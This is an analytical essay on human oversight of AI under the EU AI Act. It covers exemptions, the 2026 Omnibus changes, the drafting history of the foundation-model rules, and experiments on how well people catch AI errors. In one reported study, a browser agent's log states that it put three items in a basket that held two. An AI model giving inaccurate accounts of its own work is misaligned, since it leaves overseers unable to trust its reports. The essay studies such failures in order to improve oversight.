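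The comparison is fair, but the GDPR built on more than four decades of data protection law and practice, as Mantelero acknowledges. By the time it applied, regulators had spent years working out what its main principles meant in ordinary cases. A first AI law could not have that history to draw on, and nobody had yet worked out what "appropriately controlled and overseen by humans" meant in such cases.

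A general oversight principle is hard to enforce. An inspector visiting the maker of a recipe tool would need a way to tell adequate control from inadequate control, and the maker would need to know the standard before the visit. Mantelero, writing about the drafts, supports binding principles but thinks the Parliament chose poor ones. In Mantelero's view, the phrase about serving people is vague, and EU law already protects dignity and autonomy. A commitment that AI should benefit all human beings is also unrealistic, because many legitimate systems leave somebody worse off. Mantelero concludes that the list would have been of limited help to the people who design and use AI.

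Mantelero finds most of the list redundant or vague, but makes a partial exception for the requirement that design should allow appropriate human control and oversight, and counts it among the useful contributions. Mantelero would have preferred principles tailored to AI, such as public debate about whether to choose an AI system over the alternatives, and participation by the communities it affects. But the chapter concedes that lawmakers were probably not yet ready to write a good set.

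Lawmakers accepted vague wording elsewhere. In 2026 they banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban can apply even if the provider never intended the system to make such images, as long as it foreseeably produces them and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. Those words are no more precise than "appropriately controlled", but they are easier to apply because they concern a specific harm and an inspector can test whether the system produces the images, whereas a general oversight duty would have had no such test.

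Mantelero also gives a political explanation for the narrow approach. Legal systems have often tolerated the side effects of a young industry in return for its benefits. Stricter liability for steam engine explosions came only after decades of accidents, and early internet companies got limited liability for what their users posted. The EU also had few large AI companies, and regulation was its main way to influence products made elsewhere, so it had reason to regulate the industry lightly. This may explain why lawmakers settled for less than the ethics debate had led people to expect.

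### What a list of uses can miss

A closed list works badly if harmful uses appear faster than lawmakers can add them. Mantelero predicted this problem in the drafts, citing the Parliament's late rush to cover large language models. It later happened with fake intimate images. The Act became law in 2024 without expressly banning systems that make them, and the EU added a ban only after "nudification" apps had spread. Article 4a would probably not have stopped those apps, because a person can fully control an app and use it to abuse someone, but the episode shows how long it can take to add a missing use to a list.

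The Commission can close some gaps more quickly, without a new law, by adding uses to the high-risk list, which it reviews every year. It can add only uses that fall within the eight existing areas and are at least as risky as those already listed. AI companions for lonely people, for example, fall within none of the eight. Mantelero, by contrast, worries that this power lets the Commission change the reach of the Act largely on its own.

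Some omissions were deliberate. In 2023 the Parliament wanted to class the recommender systems of major social media platforms as high-risk, but the final list leaves them out. Other omissions follow from how the list defines its categories. The list covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons. Suppose a baker runs her shop through a limited company and personally backs its loan, and the bank's software assesses her own finances and recommends a refusal. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, that software falls outside the credit category because the company is the main beneficiary of the loan. If she had applied for a personal loan of the same size, the software would have needed all the oversight features in Article 14.

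The list can also cover too much. Mantelero gives the example of software that automates part of exam marking, which can fall under a broadly worded education category without posing a high risk.

### Exemptions for listed uses

Article 6(3) deals with that problem by exempting some systems whose use is on the list. Data Protection Report quotes its four conditions, any one of which can be enough. For a recruitment department, they might cover the following tools:

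| Condition in Article 6(3) | Possible example in recruitment |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting applications by warehouse |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Tidying the grammar of a recruiter's interview notes |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review | Flagging a recruiter who marks much more harshly than before |
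| It prepares for an assessment | Translating CVs into the recruiter's language |

According to the blog, the Commission's draft allows no general exemption for systems that merely seem harmless. A tool has to meet one of the four conditions, and none of them applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. Ranking applicants by suitability almost certainly counts as profiling, so the supermarket's hiring tool would not qualify for an exemption.

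Only the condition about patterns in past decisions mentions human review, and it requires that review to be "proper". As with classification in general, a provider cannot get an exemption under the Commission's draft just by adding a reviewer.

The draft guidelines also cover companies that split a system into harmless-looking parts. Suppose the software firm sells one module that extracts employment dates, another that summarises experience and a third that combines the results into a score. If the modules together influence hiring decisions, the Commission would assess them as a single high-risk system, even if the date extractor alone would qualify for an exemption. It would treat linked AI agents the same way. A component can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the decision. The draft was open for comments until 23 July 2026, according to the European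 Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption. They must document the assessment before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to authorities on request. The Omnibus kept these duties but reduced the information providers have to register. In 2023 the Parliament had wanted a stricter procedure, in which a provider would notify the national authority, which would have three months to object. Mantelero thought this would be cumbersome, and it probably would have been. But under the simpler procedure, a provider's mistake may go unnoticed until the system has harmed someone.

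Whether a system must have oversight features can depend on the provider's judgement. The maker of a CV translator may conclude that its product is only preparatory, in which case it does not have to provide oversight features. But if the translator turns "forklift licence" into "driving licence", a qualified applicant may lose the job, just as if a ranking tool had marked them down.

Timing can also keep a listed system outside the rules. The Omnibus explains that if a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the cut-off date in Article 111, it can keep selling that system without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The software firm therefore has a reason to sell its hiring tool early and be cautious about changing it, though replacing the language model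 might well count as a significant change.

### Machinery moves to separate rules

The 2026 reform also changed how the Act treats machinery. The supermarket's warehouse might use a driverless forklift with an AI system that detects people and applies the brakes. The original Act would have applied Article 14 directly to that system if it met the other conditions for being high-risk. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly.

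The lawmakers still intended the forklift to be subject to human oversight. To avoid overlaps with the EU's Machinery Regulation, they instructed the Commission to add requirements to that law, which must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. These should apply by 2 August 2028, the date the AI Act's own rules begin to apply to other regulated products. If the Commission finishes on time and stays close to Article 14, the forklift's manufacturer may notice little difference.

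Employers' duties are less certain. The AI Act provisions that the Commission must reflect include the design requirements and several duties of providers, but not Article 26, which requires deployers to appoint competent overseers. EU workplace safety law may fill much of this gap because it already requires employers to train people who use dangerous equipment, but it does not specifically require them to give someone the authority to overrule an AI system.

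The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that plans a forklift's shortest route would normally be outside the definition, but it would be included if a fault could send the forklift down an aisle full of staff.

### Binding law that reaches other systems

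Systems outside the high-risk rules are still subject to other laws. The most important for oversight of individual decisions is Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts significant, solely automated decisions whether or not a system is on the AI Act's high-risk list. An organisation can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

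The AI Act's credit category expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Suppose a bank's software flags a customer's payments as suspicious and freezes her account the day before her rent is due. The bank may have no duty of human oversight under Article 14, but she may have a right under the GDPR to have a person review her case. Under the SCHUFA judgment, she could have the same right if an outside firm supplied the fraud score and the bank's staff almost always froze accounts that scored above a certain number.

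However, Article 22 is much narrower than a general oversight duty. It protects only individuals, so it does not help a company whose account is frozen. It covers only significant decisions, so it would not apply to the recipe tool. The person affected usually has to find out about the decision and object, whereas an overseer under Article 14 should be watching for problems before anyone complains. Article 22 also does not require the software's maker to build in a stop button or a display that explains the score. If the bank bought a system that nobody can interpret, the employee who reviews the frozen account may have only the customer's word and an unexplained score to judge by.

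The AI literacy duty is broader, covering providers and deployers of all AI systems, including the recipe tool, but it requires less. Under the amended Article 4, companies must consider what their staff already know and on whom they use the system, but they need not guarantee any individual's level of literacy. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the change to 27 July 2026.

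An AI-literate employee is more likely to notice that the recipe tool has left out the instruction to boil the beans. But Article 4 does not give that employee the authority to withdraw the recipe, time to check the tool's other recipes, or a control to switch the tool off.

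## How well do people oversee AI systems in practice?

In experiments, people overseeing AI systems miss many errors and also overrule systems that are right. They do better when they know the work well and check for the specific things that could have gone wrong. Most of the evidence comes from short tasks in laboratories or online. None of it comes from companies complying with Article 14 of the AI Act, which will not apply until December 2027.

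### Doubts that predate the AI Act

In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, people read the files of defendants awaiting trial and decided what should happen to them. Some participants also saw a risk score from an algorithm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the score did not make their decisions more accurate, and that in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions because people anchored on the number.

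Ben Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). According to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Green objects that such policies rely on people being able to oversee algorithms, which has not been shown. A human sign-off may even help to legitimise a flawed system. Green wanted institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do it.

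The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, AI, and the two together performed. On average, the combination did better than people alone but slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone. Results varied widely between experiments.

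Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended largely on which was better at the task to begin with. In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When identifying birds in photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

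Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average, which weakens the case for relying mainly on them to meet Article 14. However, most of these experiments predate today's AI systems, and an average across so many different tasks is weak evidence about any one product.

### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran an experiment similar to the case of the supermarket's hiring tool. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 members of the public add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who looked at 12 pairs of these people and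 chose whom to hire for the adding task or whom to lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had performed.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI recommendations. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

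Despite the warning, the professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone had tended to favour women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also pushed choices against Italians. (Everybody who had the generic AI got the warning, so they might have followed it even more without one.)

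When the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, not much more often than chance. Most of them would have earned more by following every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. But a weak influence in one direction can still change who gets a job when a tool ranks nine thousand people.

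The professionals also had their own biases. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones, and the fair AI did not reduce this bias. Their stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one. So a software firm that removes nationality from its tool can't assume that nationality no longer affects the decision.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants discussed how they made such decisions at work. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They also said they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. For example, a recruiter may eventually find out that a new employee is bad at the job, but almost never finds out that a rejected applicant would have been good at it.

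The sample was large and made up of people who do this kind of work, which is unusual in this field. But hiring a stranger for five minutes of arithmetic only loosely resembles filling a warehouse job. The participants also made the decisions themselves, with advice from the AI, so the experiment does not show how a separate overseer with no hiring targets would have behaved.

The JRC's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends continuously monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This makes sense because someone who sees one pair of applicants at a time can hardly notice that a tool favours men in general. The second reviewer whom Baum and Laux suggest would be better placed to notice. Gaube, Langer and colleagues call this kind of monitoring "systemic" oversight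 in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026).

### People supervising AI agents

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as writing a program or comparing prices on several websites. The people overseeing them often see only the finished work and a record of how the agent did it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

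In one task, for example, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

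They did some checking of their own on the code in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases it was too general to help, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they looked at the evidence and did not understand what it meant. An employer who only counted how often its staff checked the agent's work would have thought they were doing well.

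Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If these results hold more widely, a supermarket chain should choose overseers who know recruitment well, and should not expect a course on AI tools to replace that knowledge.

Feedback may have helped too. Halfway through, participants saw how well their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. They checked no more often, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the gain may have come from practice or from suspecting a trap, which one participant admitted. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed 75% of them in one task and 8% in another, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

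A clearer display does not necessarily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, people used the agent's existing screen, which lists and summarises its steps. People and agent together got the answer wrong in ten of twelve attempts when asked how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In an easier task, ordering a pizza, one participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the basket and believed this, although the basket held only two.

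After testing three other designs, the researchers built a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain. When participants missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. This increase in misplaced confidence is more worrying, because a confident overseer has no reason to look again. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

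### Why overseers miss errors

Automation bias is partly sensible, because checking a tool that is nearly always right is usually a waste of time, so people turn to other things. Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is therefore especially likely with reliable systems, and that a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". A recruiter whose tool misreads one CV in two thousand, rather than one in twenty, may go for weeks without seeing a mistake and is then less likely to notice the next one.

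The coding study suggests that alertness can fade quickly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this evidence is tentative. Still, it is a reason to doubt that planting errors in a training session, as Spain's AI regulator suggests, will keep recruiters alert for long.

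Overseers can also lose focus without trusting the system too much. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander.

Lack of time also weakens oversight, because even an attentive overseer may have to skip the reading. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described being "more mindless" when rushing, "because I just need to get it done".

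Formal authority to override a system can also be hard to use in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that overriding a system must not harm the overseer's career where managers measure how many cases staff process. Suppose the supermarket chain judges its recruiters by files closed per day. Regardless of the company's oversight policy, a recruiter who stops to question a ranking will close fewer files than a colleague who accepts it.

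People do sometimes oversee AI systems well. An article in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, mentions child welfare workers who corrected bad algorithmic advice and drivers who took over from their autonomous cars in time. But it also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

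### When the system is more accurate than the overseer

Oversight is hardest to justify on grounds of accuracy when the overseer is worse at the task than the system. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that companies often buy an AI system to avoid human mistakes and then ask the same humans to check it, giving medical diagnosis as an example.

In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system and a group of physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. In more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The physicians were generalists, and Park (2026), writing for the South Korean news site iNews24,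 reports the objection that hospitals would normally give such hard cases to specialists or a team. EconoTimes notes in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) that the simulation did not establish whether patients would fare better.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports a similar result from an April study, also in *Science*. In that study, an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors on cases that included real patients from a Boston emergency department.

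Microsoft's study compared an AI system with physicians. It did not test physicians overseeing the system, but its results show why that would be difficult. A physician who replaced the system's diagnosis with their own whenever the two differed would lower accuracy on the hard cases from 83% to 36%, because the final diagnosis would always be the physician's. To improve on 83%, the physician would have to recognise when their own diagnosis is more likely to be right than the system's.

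Checking a suggested diagnosis may be easier than making one. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease can still order the blood test that rules it out, and may know something about the patient that is not in the file. Another experiment would be needed to show whether this is enough to make the physician a useful overseer.

An overseer who corrects many of a system's errors can still make the results worse by overriding a small share of its correct decisions. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. An overseer reviews them all and corrects 40% of the errors, which is 20. The overseer also overrides some of the 950 correct decisions, and because there are only two possible answers, each of these overrides creates a new error. Overriding 20 correct decisions, or about 2.1% of them, would cancel out the corrections, and overriding more would make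 the results worse. At 5%, total errors would rise from 50 to about 78.

The limit gets tighter as the system improves. If the system made only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, the same overseer would correct 4 and could override only 0.4% of the 990 correct decisions without adding more errors than they removed. If it made 200 errors, the limit would be 10%.

These figures are based on counting all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose each error the overseer corrects would have done five times as much harm as each one they introduce, as might be the case if the corrected errors are missed tumours and the introduced ones are unnecessary scans. The limit in the original example then rises from 2.1% to about 10.5%. An organisation therefore needs to know which mistakes it most wants to prevent before it decides how readily its overseers should intervene.

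One response is to show people only the cases where they are likely to help. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The system goes ahead if the set has a single answer, and a person chooses if there are several. This has made the final decisions more accurate for certain tasks. But nobody reviews the cases in which the system is confident and wrong, unless the organisation also checks a random sample.

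### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the aim of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can reduce risk only if four conditions are met at the same time. The examples apply these conditions to a recruiter.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it could fail in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the system or its effects | The recruiter can move an applicant up the list, but the letters have already gone out |
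| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of what would reduce it | The recruiter doesn't know that the tool can't read two-column CVs |
| Self-control | The ability to decide on an action and carry it out | The recruiter is at the end of a double shift and can't concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests | The recruiter agrees with the tool's bias against older applicants |

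The list helps to diagnose failures because each condition needs a different remedy. Better explanations, for example, will not help a recruiter who has no power to stop the letters. The AI Act addresses some of these conditions. Article 14 requires controls and information, and Article 26 requires competence and authority, but neither mentions the overseer's intentions. A well-trained recruiter with full authority could use an override to lower the ranking of applicants with foreign names, and the JRC's results suggest that personal preferences do influence such decisions.

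Sterz and colleagues arrived at the conditions by argument, and they left words such as "sufficient" open so that the conditions could fit different jobs. As a result, it can be hard to tell in advance whether somebody meets them. The people in the coding study could read and change every line, had the requirements to hand and had nothing else to do, yet they missed most of the hidden defects. Sterz and colleagues could reply that these people lacked sufficient knowledge, but nobody could have been sure of that before seeing the results.

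### Testing oversight under Article 14

The experiments can't show whether Article 14 works. No software firm has yet had to build a hiring tool to the article's standard, so researchers have no such tools to compare with ordinary ones. The JRC's professionals received a warning and an explanation of each recommendation, but they were not overseers whom an employer had trained and given authority over a system they used every day. Short programming tasks are not on the Act's high-risk list. The studies do show that a warning or a clearer screen was not enough by itself.

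An experiment with a finished tool also does not measure any effect the law may have during development. A firm that has to plan for oversight may find a fault and fix it then, so recruiters never have to catch it.

People may also oversee AI differently at work than in a study. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, observe that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to look at real workplaces. Behaviour at work can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. A study that ended early would have given a misleading picture of the tool's effect.

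Authorities will therefore need ways to test particular products and employers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods ranging from checklists to experiments.

A checklist turns the law into questions for an auditor, such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has had training. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) provides one for hiring tools, with questions such as whether overseers can correct a CV that the system has misread and whether the system suspends itself when its uncertainty passes a set threshold. A small firm can work through such a list without hiring a psychologist, and two auditors should reach similar answers. Checklists also work well for finding safeguards that are plainly missing.

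But a company can complete every item on a checklist and still have overseers who catch nothing. Adding more items doesn't solve this, because countless details might matter, from shift length to the wording of a warning. Langer and colleagues also worry about audits that rely on explanations given afterwards, since a company can defend almost any arrangement as the best possible.

In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, step in when they should, and override the decisions that need overriding. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it costs much more and requires people who know how to run such studies. The results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear how often a company should repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff.

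Small tests can also mislead. If a hypothetical recruiter catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the observed catch rate is 40%, but the recruiter's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Wrongful overrides are even harder to measure. In the calculation above, the result depended on whether the overseer overrode more or less than 2.1% of the correct decisions. In a test with 100 correct decisions, an overseer with a true rate of 1% would make one wrongful override on average and an overseer with a true rate of 3% would make three, so chance could easily make the worse overseer look better.

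Some risks have no agreed right answer to test against. An auditor can plant a misread CV and see whether the recruiter notices, but planting an "unfair" ranking is much harder because fairness has several definitions and a ranking can't satisfy all of them at once.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by adding an experiment where a checklist gives no clear result. This would suit hiring tools quite well, because the software firm could run one large experiment with recruiters from several customers, which no single employer could afford. The supermarket chain would then have to check only the conditions specific to it, such as whether its recruiters have as much time for each file as those in the experiment had.

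### Accountability and dignity

Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) lists human dignity, legitimacy and accountability among the values it can promote. A rejected applicant may want someone who can explain the decision and has the power to change it. People do not always know that an automated system has judged them. A 2025 paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that this can create an imbalance of power between them and the organisations that control the systems. According to *Better together*, a legal article on oversight and fairness, the EU's Court of Justice has held in landmark cases that meaningful human intervention contributes to the fairness of automated decisions.

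The experiments described above measured correct answers or compared how men and women fared. They did not measure whether the people affected could get an explanation or challenge the result. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that full automation is sometimes ruled out for legal or ethical reasons. In those cases, the fair comparison is with people working alone, whom people with AI outperformed by 0.64 standard deviations in their data.

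This is a good reply to anyone who would remove people from a decision as soon as a machine scores higher, but it is less help to an employer whose overseers are ineffective. According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, knowledge and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A recruiter who can't see the CV or change the ranking therefore can't be held morally responsible for the rejection. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* notes that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they hear that a human is involved. That trust is misplaced if the human is powerless, and Green worried that oversight would legitimise flawed systems in this way.

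Accuracy and accountability may also require human involvement at different points in the process. A recruiter who second-guesses thousands of an AI tool's rankings may add more errors than they remove. They could do more good by hearing complaints, because an applicant may supply a fact the tool never had, for instance that she spent the five-year gap in her CV running her father's warehouse.

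## How did oversight come to be left out of the foundation-model rules?

In December 2022 EU governments agreed on a text that could have extended the human oversight requirement to general-purpose AI systems. Six months later the European Parliament wrote separate rules for foundation models that did not mention human oversight. When negotiators merged the two texts in late 2023, they kept the Parliament's focus on models and dropped the governments' extension of the high-risk requirements. The drafts show what changed at each step but give few reasons.

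### The Commission's proposal and the first exclusion

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI systems and included no duties specific to foundation models. Suppliers of "pre-trained models" appeared only in a recital, under which they were to cooperate, as appropriate, with the companies that built and used the systems. Kutterer (2024) explains in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that the Commission expected the provider of a high-risk system to obtain the information it needed. At the time, the Commission was mostly thinking of models that were each trained for a specific task.

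That was a reasonable expectation for such models. A software firm that bought a model to spot forklift licences in scanned CVs could test it on a few thousand CVs and know fairly well how it would perform. A language model is much harder to test that way, because each new instruction can bring out behaviour that nobody has checked.

The Council then drafted its own version, which was revised by each six-month presidency as national governments took turns in the chair. In late 2021 the Slovenian presidency added an Article 52a, under which selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring it within the Act. A company that gave the system a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would become the provider. With the hiring tool, the software firm would have had all of a provider's duties and the AI developer none.

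According to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, a group of AI researchers later objected that the Commission's draft had effectively exempted the developers of general-purpose models from several requirements. They argued that the EU should regulate such AI across its whole life cycle.

### The Council's Article 4b

According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the French presidency replaced the Slovenian article on 13 May 2022. The presidency's draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), added Articles 4a to 4c, which are unrelated to the Parliament's later Article 4a on general principles. Article 4b covered general-purpose systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems or as components of them, including those sold as pre-trained models.

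Article 4b would have required these systems to meet the rules on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity, and most of the rules on instructions for use. It left out Article 14, on human oversight, and Article 12, on keeping logs. Small and medium-sized companies would have been exempt from all these requirements.

The presidency did not explain why it chose those articles, beyond saying that it wanted a better balance between the providers of general-purpose systems and the providers of high-risk systems that may use them. Oversight and logging both concern what happens while a system is running, so the drafters may have thought of them as work for whoever builds the finished product. If so, they applied the idea inconsistently, because they kept the part of Article 13 that, in the Commission's proposal, required instructions to describe the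 oversight measures. The provider of a general-purpose system could therefore have had to describe measures that it had no duty to build.

By the end of the year, under the Czech presidency, the Council had dropped this list. Ministers adopted its negotiating position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2022), on 6 December 2022. The new Article 4b required the same kind of general-purpose system to meet "the requirements established in Title III, Chapter 2", which covered Articles 8 to 15 and so included human oversight.

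However, the requirements would have applied only through implementing acts, which are detailed rules made under a law. The Commission would have had to adopt these within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, to "specify and adapt" the requirements to general-purpose systems in light of technical feasibility, among other things. Until the implementing acts applied, a provider's main duty under Article 4b would have been to cooperate with companies that built high-risk systems on its product and to give them the information they needed.

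The Council's cover note to ministers described the article more narrowly, as applying "certain requirements" for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones as well, whereas Article 4b referred to the whole chapter. The article's wording matters more because it would have been the law. The Commission's power to adapt how a requirement applied did not obviously include a power to drop it. But the Commission could have reduced the oversight requirement to very little, and a court might have had to decide whether it had gone too far.

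Article 14 would have needed some adaptation, because the AI developer behind the hiring tool does not design the recruiter's screen and may not know there is a recruiter. An adapted version might have required the developer to give the software firm a reliable way to cancel a running task, or a warning when the model was likely to misread a document. This is a guess, since nobody wrote these rules.

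Under Article 4c, providers could also have avoided Article 4b by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions. They had to do so in good faith, could not rely on the exclusion if they had sufficient reason to expect misuse, and had to act against misuse they discovered. Even so, a provider could have written "not for use in recruitment" and similar exclusions into its terms, and left a regulator to prove that it had sufficient reason to expect misuse.

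Kutterer suggests that leaving the details to an implementing act avoided a clash between governments whose views were increasingly diverging. The Council adopted its position days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it had settled the text before the product became widely known and made the question urgent.

### The Parliament's Article 28b

The Parliament was slower and could take ChatGPT into account. In March 2023 the two members leading its work, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, proposed a first set of duties. Meyer (2023) reported in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* that they wanted outside auditors to check general-purpose systems for performance, predictability, safety and interpretability. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a system produced a particular output.

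By June the Parliament had moved these duties from systems to the models underneath them. Article 28b covered every foundation model, whether a company sold it on its own, built it into a product, offered paid access to it or released it as open source. Recital 60e noted that companies can reuse one model in countless other systems. Recital 60g added that downstream providers lack control over a model's development, and that the resulting imbalance of power called for sharing responsibilities more fairly.

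Most of the duties in Article 28b(2) resemble the requirements for high-risk systems. The first column uses the article numbers from the 2023 draft.

| Requirement for high-risk systems | Counterpart for foundation models in Article 28b(2) |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | (a) Identify, reduce and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks, and document those that remain |
| Data governance (Article 10) | (b) Use only datasets that are subject to appropriate governance, including checks for bias |
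| Technical documentation and instructions (Articles 11 and 13) | (e) Write extensive documentation and intelligible instructions for downstream providers |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | (d) Enable logging of energy and resource use, but not of the model's outputs |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | None |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | (c) Achieve appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity |
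| Quality management (Article 17) | (f) Set up a quality management system |
| Registration (Article 51) | (g) Register the model in the EU database |

Human oversight is the only requirement in the table with no counterpart, though record-keeping barely has one. The French presidency had left out the same two subjects a year earlier.

The Parliament was still interested in oversight. In the same vote it strengthened the duties of deployers, who would have to implement human oversight of high-risk systems to the extent that they controlled those systems. The people they appointed to oversee them would have to be competent, properly qualified and trained, and have the necessary resources.

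### A principle without a matching duty

The Parliament's Article 4a makes the omission harder to explain. It applied general principles, including human agency and oversight, to "AI systems or foundation models", and its second paragraph set out how companies would comply. For high-risk systems, the principles were "translated into" Articles 8 to 15, including the human oversight duty in Article 14, and the related duties of providers and deployers. For foundation models, they were "translated into" Articles 28 to 28b, none of which mentions human oversight.

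Article 28b covered the other principles better, with one paragraph on data governance, one on safety and cybersecurity, and one on energy use. The principle of transparency corresponded to the documentation duty and, for models that generate content, to a duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

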